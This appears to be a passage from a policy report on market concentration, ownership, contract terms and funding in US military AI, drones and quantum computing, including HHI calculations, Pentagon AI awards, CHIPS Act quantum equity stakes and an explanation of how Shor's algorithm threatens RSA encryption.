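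On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later broke with Anthropic over its contract terms. According to Newser's *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), the Pentagon had signed seven companies for classified work by 1 May 2026.

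| Stage | Firms | Calculation | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | 4 × 25² | 2,500 |
| The same group without Anthropic | Google, OpenAI, xAI | 3 × 33.3² | 3,333 |
| May 2026, classified networks | Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection | 7 × 14.3² | about 1,430 |

Losing one supplier raised the minimum Herfindahl-Hirschman index by a third. The new agreements then more than halved it, to below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The table leaves out Oracle, the eighth company on some lists, because it mainly supplies data centres.

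The improvement on classified networks may be larger than the table shows. Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon had certified two models for classified systems, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Two equal suppliers would score 5,000, but if soldiers used Claude for nearly everything, the true score was close to 10,000.

But the seven companies are not fully independent. Newser noted that Nvidia backs Reflection. If the two count as a single supplier with two-sevenths of the market, the index rises to about 1,840, just over the threshold. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one company as well raises it to about 2,240. These figures are too high if each firm decides for itself, since a minority stake does not amount to control, but 1,430 is too low if the stakes influence what the firms do. Microsoft and Amazon also earn much of their AI revenue by selling access to other companies'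 models, so buyers choosing between suppliers may be offered the same models.

Toh and Ayoub found similar dependence among smaller contractors. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and the drone maker Shield AI both rely on Palantir for key components. Anthropic reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. When such a company wins a contract, the Pentagon formally gains a supplier, but part of the work still depends on a firm it was already using.

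### Why contract ceilings mislead

News reports often give a contract's ceiling, which is the most the government may spend on it. Obligations are the sums the government has legally committed so far, and outlays are the sums it has paid. Toh and Ayoub list both obligations and ceilings for the main contracts of Palantir and Anduril, and the two figures can differ greatly.

| Contract | Supplier | Obligated ($ million) | Ceiling ($ million) | Share used |
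|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army-wide software agreement, 2025 | Palantir | 71 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Augmented-reality headsets, 2025 | Anduril | 139 | 22,000 | 0.6% |
| Maven Smart System, 2024 | Palantir | 293 | 1,275 | 23% |
| Border surveillance towers, 2020 | Anduril | 862 | 2,000 | 43% |
| Counter-drone defences, 2022 | Anduril | 906 | 968 | 94% |
| Army data platform, 2019 | Palantir | 550 | 571 | 96% |

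The headset contract's ceiling is more than 20 times that of the counter-drone contract, but less than a sixth as much money has been committed to it. The Army first gave the headset work to Microsoft in 2018, got no effective prototype and transferred the contract to Anduril. Palantir's $10 billion agreement merged 75 existing contracts into one, so much of its ceiling covers work the Army was already buying.

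The gap between the ceilings on AI contracts and the money agencies have obligated has grown across the federal government. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions. In their 2022 data, agencies had obligated $261 million of a possible $355 million, or 74%. The share fell to 15% in 2024 and 8% in 2026, when agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion. This is partly because new contracts have had less time to use up their money. Even so, using ceilings to measure AI spending in 2026 would give a figure about 13 times the government's actual commitments.

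The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of the total possible value of the contracts. Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the firms held only one or two contracts, and took this as a sign of a healthy market. But they also found that a small number of firms held much of the value, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, gives tiny suppliers almost no weight however many there are. Their search for the words "artificial intelligence" also misses contracts that describe the same software differently, and counts the whole value of contracts in which AI plays a small part. Brookings, which published the study, discloses that Amazon is a donor.

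Secrecy makes public figures for this spending too low. González cited an estimate that American military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022, and thought the real value was probably much higher. The Pentagon's list of AI projects is secret, and an intelligence agency can classify all its spending on AI. Many of the more than 400 pages that The Intercept (2026) obtained through its lawsuit were heavily redacted.

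Measuring concentration properly would require data on yearly payments to each supplier, broken down by product type. Subcontractor payments would have to be credited to the company that did the work, because otherwise money that Palantir passes to a model maker would be counted as Palantir's. Committees with clearance would need the classified totals. Usage figures would also help, since an army can pay the same amount for each of seven models and run nearly all its work on one.

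Even the government may know little about what it pays for. Toh and Ayoub point out that federal law exempts companies new to defence work from certifying their costs and prices. Critics of the certification rules say the paperwork keeps newcomers out. That is a fair point about a small start-up, but a much weaker one when the newcomer is one of the richest companies in the world, or when only one supplier can do the job.

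### Old contractors and new ones

Technology firms are still a small part of the defence industry by revenue. According to Toh and Ayoub, Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and RTX took in $35 billion. Anduril took in $912 million and Palantir $903 million, together about 2.4% of Lockheed's figure.

Anduril and Palantir attract attention because of their growth. Among the 100 largest defence contractors, Anduril had the highest median annual growth between 2016 and 2025, at 143%, and Palantir came fifth with 54%. Both started with little defence revenue, which makes percentage growth look large. Anduril had $27 million in 2019, and Palantir had $15 million in 2011. Investors nevertheless expect the growth to continue. They valued Palantir at $324 billion in February 2026, more than four of the five largest traditional arms makers.

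Toh and Ayoub worry that the military may be replacing one concentrated market with another. Their revenue figures do not yet show this, because the traditional companies still earn far more. The new companies' products are better evidence for the concern. Palantir's software combines the information officers use to choose targets, and Anduril's Lattice software connects drones, sensors and weapons to their operators. A company that receives 1% of the budget can matter a great deal if the military's other systems must connect to its product.

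The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that SpaceX received $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft and $2.29 billion for a military data network, both without competition. Together, the awards are more than three times the combined 2025 defence revenue of Anduril and Palantir. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected, wanted several suppliers for both projects, and wrote a limit on non-competitive awards into its spending bill, which is not yet law. Congress could respond because it knew which company had received the awards and how much they were worth.

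### The autonomous warfare budget

In 2026, the Pentagon asked for far more money for drones than it is likely to get. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to produce thousands of cheap drones. DefenseScoop reported that the group's budget would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to as much as $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027. The higher figure is about 60 times what Anduril earned from all its defence work in 2025.

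The administration put nearly all of its proposed funding for drone production, $53.6 billion, into a $350 billion reconciliation request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority, so Republicans would not have needed Democratic votes. Republican-led House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in the annual budget. The annual budget also gives Congress more control, because agencies have to answer its questions each year to get more money.

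The Republicans then lost both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer the path but still hoped to reach the same total by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The House Appropriations Committee had offered the group $1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists an additional $3 billion. Either sum would be several times the group's 2026 budget but a small fraction of the request. Neither bill is law, and the stopgap funding the government expires on 11 December.

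The same request included $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government itself would own. This could have reduced dependence on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, since a Pentagon with its own data centres could change model suppliers without needing a cloud company's cooperation. The Pentagon would still have needed chips from Nvidia or another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a permanent home for these programmes, on 30 September 2026. It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level organisations that run American military operations. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explained that it would also have some of a military service's powers over people, money and purchasing. The target date is 1 October 2027.

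Congress has to approve the Pentagon's planned autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM, first. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that a 3 December memo set out a plan to have a commander ready for nomination by early January, while the chair of the House Armed Services Committee was signalling doubt. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) had already described problems with funding and personnel. A single command would let Congress question one office about drones instead of having to ask each service. It would also concentrate the choice of suppliers in that office, so a company with good connections there would need fewer elsewhere.

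The suppliers are merging before the money arrives. On 5 November 2026 Shield AI agreed to buy Echodyne, which makes small radars for detecting drones, for up to $5.3 billion. Shield AI expects to complete the purchase in early 2027 if regulators approve. The Vanguard USA's *Shield AI buys Echodyne radar maker for $5.3 billion* (2026) reported that investors valued Shield AI at $28.8 billion in the accompanying funding round. Taylor's *Simulation and sensor-modeling technology firm acquired by Shield AI* (2026), which covered its purchase of a simulation company in June, reported a valuation of $12.7 billion in a round that closed earlier in the year.

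The Echodyne deal would not change the HHI for drones, because Echodyne does not make drones, but it still matters to competitors. Companies have built Echodyne's radars into hundreds of security and counter-drone systems, and some of those companies may soon have to buy a critical part from a rival. Shield AI has promised to keep selling the radars separately, but ownership records will not show whether it sells them on equal terms.

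### Google's return and the robot makers' pledge

Since selling Boston Dynamics, Google has returned to robotics through software, including the models for the Atlas humanoid. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Google has also invested in Apptronik, a Texas company that makes humanoids.

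Selling software to many manufacturers could give Google a wider reach than owning one of them, since the same model can run in machines from several companies. A shareholder register would list Hyundai as the owner of Boston Dynamics but would not show Google's reach through software. The known uses are in factories, so they are evidence of commercial dependence but provide no evidence about weapons.

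In October 2022 six robot makers, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree, published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They pledged not to add weapons to their advanced mobile robots or to the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible". They did not object to existing military technology.

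The pledge has three gaps. First, Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robots compete with Spot, did not sign, and a year earlier it had displayed a robot with a rifle mounted on top. A buyer who wants an armed robot dog can choose another seller. Second, the pledge covers only its signatories, not their affiliates. Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics, also includes Hyundai Rotem, which makes tanks and unmanned military vehicles. Third, a company loses track of a robot once it sells it, particularly through a reseller, as with the Spot robots that ICE ordered from Radeco.

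The hardest test of the pledge came in May 2024, when Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Observers thought it resembled a Unitree model. The company said it did not sell to the military, but the robot could still have been one of its products, because Unitree sells cheap robots to the public and anyone can buy one and attach a weapon. The pledge may well have stopped its signatories from building armed robots themselves, but it could not stop an army from doing so, and no outside body checks compliance or punishes breaches.

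### Chinese robot makers and the state

One of the two broad groups of Chinese suppliers is state-owned arms companies, which build robots directly for the military. The state also pays for the robots and commands the forces that use them. One of these companies, China South Industries Group, showed armed four-legged "robot wolves" in 2024, and similar machines took part in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

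Unitree belongs to the commercial group. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, controls it, and its investors include technology companies and state-backed funds. On paper, this is similar to an American start-up with venture capital and a few government contracts, but the legal setting differs much more. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the official policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology. With these powers, the government has little need to buy shares in a company to gain its cooperation.

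The American government can also pressure companies it doesn't own, for example through the Defense Production Act and the supply chain risk designation. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public, take it to court and go on to sell shares. There is no comparable public case of a Chinese robot maker fighting the military over contract terms. Such companies may comply, or their disputes may stay private, and ownership records don't show which.

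### Influence without ownership

Company executives can shape what the state buys without any ownership ties to it. For example, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead Hegseth's Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare that will identify gaps in military capability and propose solutions. Musk and Luckey run companies that sell such solutions. They also know a great deal about rockets and drones, and the study would probably be worse informed without people like them.

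Toh and Ayoub list similar ties inside the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in 2025 with responsibility for purchasing strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab became lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit that advises on AI. The Army says they have no part in its contracts, but they could still help their employers by persuading officers that the Army needs more of their products.

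Lobbying is better documented. In 2025, Palantir spent $4.4 million on it, Anduril $1.7 million and Lockheed Martin $11.7 million. Relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent about 30 times as much as Lockheed, although some of its lobbying concerned other customers. Emile Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability", an argument that can change policy without any payment.

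Partnerships are harder to trace than acquisitions. In the six weeks after the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all announced partnerships with defence technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril to bid for contracts together, according to Tech Policy Press' *Booming Military Spending on AI Is a Windfall for Tech*. None of these companies had to buy another. Meta went further, buying 49% of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor that prepares training data, and hiring its chief executive.

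Project Meridian's report is due on 28 January 2027. A recommendation to buy equipment that SpaceX or Anduril sells would not prove self-interest, since those companies may make the best equipment. A requirement so specific that only one of them could meet it would be stronger evidence.

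## Ownership and funding records for quantum computers

Unlike ownership and funding records for drones and AI models, those for quantum computers concern a future capability, so they mean little without some idea of how far away that capability is.

### What a codebreaking quantum computer would do

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a password agree on a secret over an open line. RSA, one of the main systems, starts from two large prime numbers. The owner keeps the primes secret but can share their product with anyone. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer. In RSA-2048, a common version, the product has up to 617 digits, and the best attack using an ordinary computer would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography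 in industrial applications* (2026).

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the secret primes that multiply to give a public number, by looking for a repeating pattern. Suppose the public number is 21 and the starting number is 2. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and so on) by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then 2 again, so the pattern repeats every six steps. This means that 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The 7 shares the factor 7 with 21, and the 9 shares the factor 3, so the secret primes are 7 and 3. Some starting numbers give a useless pattern, in which case one picks another.

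For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a mixture of a vast number of powers and compute all the remainders in one pass, but reading the qubits gives only one result. Shor's last step therefore makes the possible results interfere like waves, so that those that don't fit the length of the pattern mostly cancel out. The remaining result is a strong clue to the length, and an ordinary computer finishes the calculation. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system.

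Qubits are prone to errors. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, calculated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) that breaking RSA-2048 would take about nine runs of about 700 million Toffoli gates each, or 6.5 billion in total. Toffoli gates are the most resource-intensive kind of step. Researchers usually assume that one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong, so an unprotected run would contain hundreds of thousands of errors.

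Error correction spreads the information in one reliable logical qubit over many physical qubits. In the surface code, the best-studied scheme, physical qubits sit in a flat grid, and some of them are measured repeatedly to detect errors in their neighbours. These measurements don't reveal the stored information, which matters because reading a qubit destroys its superposition of 0 and 1. If the hardware's error rate is low enough, a larger patch of qubits fails less often. Larger patches need more physical qubits, and most of the qubits in a codebreaking machine would be there to correct errors in the others.

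### How the estimates fell

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Their design needed about 6,190 logical qubits, averaging about 3,200 physical qubits for each. Gidney's 2025 version needs 1,399 logical qubits and fewer than a million physical ones, or about 700 for each. The assumed hardware hardly changed, so the twentyfold reduction came from better mathematics.

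The 2026 estimates are lower still, but most of them also assume different hardware. The "Pinnacle" design from the firm Iceberg Quantum would need fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that each qubit would need ten connections, which a flat chip can't provide, and that nobody has thoroughly simulated the error-correcting codes. It argues that a machine with half a million qubits on a flat grid is a more feasible way to break elliptic-curve encryption, and would need only minutes to do so.

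*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms held by lasers, which researchers can move next to one another as needed. These atoms are about a thousand times slower than superconducting qubits. The 10,000 figure is for the smallest possible machine, and breaking RSA-2048 in about three months would take about 102,000 atoms.

The lowest estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 encryption in a few days comes from the French company Alice & Bob. It builds cat qubits, which store information in light and can almost completely suppress one of the two main types of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the task would take 22,593 cat qubits and 3.14 days. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the calculation assumes that a cat qubit can avoid that type of error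 for 100 years, while the company's researchers have reported 44 minutes. If the qubits avoided it for about an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 of them.

| Published | Type of qubit | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026 | Superconducting, ten connections each | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
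| March 2026 | Atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 to about 45,000 | 3.14 days for the lower figure |

These are designs on paper. Alice & Bob has a commercial interest in a low estimate for its own kind of qubit, but its assumptions are public, so anyone can check them. Ivezic (2026) adds in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's figure assumes a perfect grid of qubits, and that defective qubits on a real chip would increase the resources needed.

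### The machines of 2026

Rigetti, a Californian company that makes superconducting chips, has a 108-qubit machine. Its operations on pairs of qubits go wrong about once in 200 times, according to Rigetti (2026), which is five times the error rate the estimates assume. The company aims to reach about 1,000 qubits within roughly three years, but Gidney's design needs nearly a thousand times as many.

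Counting physical qubits understates recent progress, because engineers have also learned to combine them into logical qubits. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reported that Infleqtion had linked 30 logical qubits using 80 atoms. That is fewer than three atoms per logical qubit, which gives much less protection against errors than a computation of 700 million steps would need. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atoms in one array, but the array can't yet compute.

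Company plans give a rough idea of when the first codebreaking quantum computer might be built. D-Wave is working on a machine with 100 logical qubits that could perform more than a million operations. IBM's 2025 roadmap aimed for 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029, then 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations in 2033. If IBM keeps to this schedule, its 2033 machine would come close to what one of Gidney's runs requires. Quantum companies have often missed their targets, so the 2030s are a reasonable guess and the late 2020s look too early. But a further improvement in the mathematics would bring the date forward, and it would not appear in any budget.

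### Reading today's messages later

The date matters already, because agencies can store encrypted messages until a codebreaking machine exists. A common rule of thumb, from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, is that an organisation is already in trouble if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until a codebreaking machine exists

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 25 years, the ministry takes 7 years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 14 years. The last message sent under the old system, in year 7, must stay secret until year 32, so it is at risk for 18 years.

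The remedy is post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards in August 2024. Switching to the new encryption doesn't protect data that somebody has already copied. Ciphers that use a single shared key are in much less danger, since the best known quantum attack on the strongest common one, AES-256, would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

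Surveillance that searches old recordings would be unusually difficult for public overseers to detect, because it leaves no trace on the target's devices and needs no help from a telephone company when the search is done.

### Who builds the machines

| Builder | Type of machine | Who owns it | Commerce Department award, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Superconducting | Alphabet | None |
| IBM | Superconducting | Listed, no controlling shareholder | $1 billion |
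| Microsoft | Topological | Listed, no controlling shareholder | None |
| Amazon | Cat qubits | Listed, no controlling shareholder | None |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | Listed | None |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | Listed; Honeywell is the largest shareholder | $100 million |
| PsiQuantum | Light | Private; many investment funds | $100 million |
| D-Wave | Superconducting | Listed | $100 million |
| Rigetti | Superconducting | Listed | $100 million |
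| Infleqtion | Atoms | Listed | $100 million |
| Atom Computing | Atoms | Private | $100 million |
| Diraq | Silicon chips | Private, Australian | $38 million |

The chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which makes parts for quantum computers but does not build the computers, received $375 million. Its largest shareholder is Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative independently assesses whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe their concept, then defend a detailed development plan, and finally let a government team test the hardware. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the last phase of a predecessor programme in February 2025. That November, DARPA moved IBM, Quantinuum, IonQ, Atom Computing and several others to the initiative's second stage.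 Rigetti said at the time that it had not yet advanced, and D-Wave, whose established machines can't run Shor's algorithm, was not on DARPA's lists.

DARPA's programme is better evidence of a company's progress than its share price, since the programme's experts see designs that investors don't. DARPA names the companies that advance but does not publish its full assessments, so the government knows much more than the public about each company's progress.

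Quantum computing is so far less concentrated than frontier AI, with a dozen serious builders and no agreement on the best kind of qubit. Mergers have started. insideHPC's *D-Wave in $550M Acquisition of Quantum Circuits* (2026) reported that D-Wave moved into general-purpose machines through the purchase. Once one kind of qubit clearly works, the companies that chose another may disappear quickly.

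### Two billion dollars and nine shareholdings

On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production. In return, it would receive a minority stake in each company, without control. IBM's share of the money was almost exactly half. With the percentage shares of the nine awards, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

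49.7² + 18.6² + (6 × 5.0²) + 1.9² ≈ 2,970

This index value is far above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market, but it measures the concentration of a subsidy, and a company's share of the subsidy may differ from its share of sales. The two companies that will make chips for others account for nearly all of the value. Among the seven companies that received money to develop quantum computers, the index is about 1,510, because the department deliberately spread its funding across five technologies.

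The chip factories could become the more important point of control. IBM's new subsidiary Anderon will sell quantum wafers to the whole industry, including IBM's rivals, and IBM is adding $1 billion of its own (IBM, 2026). GlobalFoundries will make Quantinuum's next ion traps (Quantinuum, 2026). If most computer makers come to rely on these two factories, having a dozen competitors will protect less against concentration than the number suggests.

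Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IonQ were not among the funding recipients. The Daily Upside's *IBM Takes a Billion-Dollar Step Toward Becoming Quantum’s Foundry King* reported that an executive at Google's quantum unit said it had declined federal funding because it came with "various conditions" that could slow research. Because Google can afford to refuse, one of the leading builders of quantum computers avoids conditions that apply to companies that need the money.

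The department turned most of the letters into contracts. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that it signed five final awards worth $775 million on 8 September. The department signed Anderon's award on 16 September and those of Atom Computing and Diraq in November. That left only Infleqtion's award, which the company still described as proposed in September.

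The terms favour the government more than the word "grant" suggests. D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave it shares worth the full $100 million at signing, but about half of the cash depends on milestones, according to Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*. Money Morning's *Uncle Sam Just Took a Slice of Rigetti for $100 Million* (2026) reports that Rigetti issued about 7.74 million shares at roughly $12.92 each and can draw $43.9 million at or soon after the award, while the other $56.1 million depends on technical goals. If Rigetti missed all of those goals and the government kept its shares, the government would have paid about $5.67 a share.

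That protects taxpayers if the technology fails, but it also gives officials considerable influence over a small company. Rigetti expects about $20 million in revenue in 2026, a fifth of the award, although it has nearly $500 million in cash and investments and could survive without the money.

### One government in several roles

The Commerce Department now owns shares in companies whose progress it also judges. When it decides that Rigetti has missed a goal, it withholds money and probably lowers the value of its own shares. It also controls exports of quantum computers, so refusing a licence could hurt a company it partly owns. NIST, the part of the department that runs the CHIPS research office, also writes the encryption standards meant to withstand these companies' future machines.

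Other parts of the government are customers. The Energy Department has chosen Infleqtion for three research projects, and national laboratories use Rigetti's machines. In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm that serves the CIA, invested in D-Wave more than a decade before the Commerce Department did.

The government has little financial reason to overlook missed milestones, since losing the entire $2 billion would barely affect the federal budget. Political embarrassment is a stronger motive. Officials who announced a bet on American leadership may prefer extending a deadline to reporting a failure. However, the stakes are passive, according to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes $2 Billion CHIPS Investment*, so the department has no say in running the companies, and the milestones require someone to check their progress. An inspector general could test the arrangement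 by comparing the department's decisions on missed milestones with the assessments of DARPA's experts, who hold no shares.

### The questions about PsiQuantum and D-Wave

Engadget's *US is taking equity stakes in IBM and other quantum computing companies* reported that two of the nine recipients have personal connections to the president's family or administration. PsiQuantum has ties to 1789 Capital, the investment firm of Donald Trump Jr., the president's son. D-Wave went public in 2022 through a deal led by Emil Michael, now the Pentagon's chief technology officer. D-Wave's share price rose sharply after the equity stakes were announced in May. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress had already pressed the Pentagon about contracts for companies associated with Trump Jr., including PsiQuantum.

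Engadget printed no reply from either man or the companies. When journalists raised similar questions about other companies that 1789 Capital backs, Trump Jr.'s spokesman said Trump Jr. does not deal with the government on their behalf.

Neither connection shows that anyone influenced an award. The Commerce Department chose the recipients, and Michael works at the Pentagon. PsiQuantum and D-Wave each received $100 million, the same as four other companies, so the amounts don't suggest favouritism. PsiQuantum had also got further with DARPA than most of its competitors. D-Wave's selection is harder to judge from outside because DARPA had not put it forward. However, the Commerce Department wanted a range of technologies, and D-Wave had just bought a company that makes general-purpose machines.

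The useful evidence would be the department's scores for the applicants it rejected, its record of meetings, and records showing whether Michael still held D-Wave shares in May. His shareholding should be the easiest to check, because senior officials must file public financial disclosures. Trump Jr. holds no public office and does not have to file them, so Congress would have to get the facts from the department or from 1789 Capital.

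### China and the smaller countries

State laboratories lead quantum computing in China. The strongest group works at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, under the physicist Pan Jianwei, and published results from a 105-qubit superconducting processor in 2025. Origin Quantum, which grew out of the same university, sells quantum computers and access to them. The state-owned operator China Telecom has its own quantum business and took control of QuantumCTek, a maker of secure communication equipment, in 2024.

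In China, private companies have withdrawn from quantum computing. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University, and Baidu handed its own to a state-backed institute in Beijing soon afterwards. Readers of American ownership records can ask whether the government or Google would control a codebreaking machine, but that question hardly arises in China. Chinese scientists publish in international journals, so outsiders can follow their progress, but the funding is much harder to trace. Analysts often put China's public spending on quantum technology at about $15 billion, but no published budget confirms this figure.

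Smaller democracies have to compete with American money. D-Wave, a spin-out of the University of British Columbia, moved its headquarters to California in 2023. BetaKit's *US government invests $200 million USD in Canadian-founded quantum firms* reports that the chief executive of Nord Quantique, in Quebec, told The Globe and Mail that US incentives were a "strong pull" that might force the company to relocate. Britain acts more as a customer. Infleqtion, an American company, says Britain has given it a £14 million contract to build a 1,000-qubit machine in the UK. Australia's federal and Queensland governments agreed in 2024 to put A$940 million into PsiQuantum, partly as equity, so the company now has shareholders in two allied countries. If PsiQuantum ever built a codebreaking machine, each country's government would want to know what the other was doing with it.

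### Money outside the public record

American records are uneven. Rigetti's filings gave the price of its shares, but Atom Computing is private. According to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026), the official announcement left out the terms of the final agreement, so the public does not know how large a stake it owns in the company.

A classified programme would not appear in these records. No leak comparable to Snowden's has since revealed what the NSA spends on codebreaking machines. An agency could also buy time on a company's machine through an ordinary-looking cloud contract. Funding records would then correctly identify the machine's owner but not its most sensitive user.

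A secret quantum computer far ahead of the public ones still seems unlikely. The government would need the same rare engineers, refrigerators and chip factories as everyone else, and several leading physicists would have to stop publishing. A mathematical advance would be much easier to hide. Gidney's 2025 paper cut the size of the required machine by a factor of twenty, and a similar discovery inside an agency would need no factory and little money.

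## Contract documents: what the companies agreed with the Pentagon

Budgets and share registers list the parties to a deal and sometimes its price, but the terms are in the contract. The Pentagon publishes almost none of its contracts for frontier AI. Most of what outsiders have read became public in 2026 through The Intercept's lawsuit and concerns a type of agreement that Congress exempted from the usual rules.

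### Other transaction agreements

Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses and procedures for bidding and settling disputes. An other transaction agreement is a binding contract outside that rulebook. Congress first let DARPA use these agreements for research in 1989, and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit, officials and the company start with a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate each term.

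An agency can describe a problem and accept short papers or presentations in response, without a formal call for bids. It then picks a company, and the two write the agreement together. If the agency chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the agency can give that company the production work without seeking other bids. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the normal limits at $500 million for a prototype and $100 million for follow-on production. Pentagon leaders can exceed both if they state in writing that the work is essential to national security and inform Congress. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, according to Tillipman. Google, OpenAI and xAI also agreed to build prototypes, with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic.

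The main argument for these agreements is that the ordinary rules drive away companies the Pentagon wants. A software firm may not want to build a special accounting system for one customer or risk its intellectual property. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, presents the agreements as a way to lower such barriers. But the legal definition of a newcomer is broad. A project can qualify for a prototype agreement by including a "nontraditional" contractor, and GAO lists Microsoft as one, although it received $1.7 billion through these agreements between 2021 and 2024.

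Spending on prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for the Pentagon's main software programmes, and a month later President Trump ordered the department to prefer them more generally. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a newer power to use them for military construction, even when the building method is not novel.

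The terms of an other transaction are harder to find out than those of an ordinary contract. The standard clauses of an ordinary contract are public, so a reader who knows which ones apply can work out many of the terms without seeing the document, but the terms of an other transaction may appear only in the agreement itself. The rules on publishing a request for bids do not apply to other transactions, and neither do the cost accounting standards that would help an auditor understand the price. Losing bidders on an ordinary contract can also protest to the GAO, which then issues a written decision that provides more information. The GAO generally can't hear a protest about an other transaction unless the complaint is that the agency should have used an ordinary contract.

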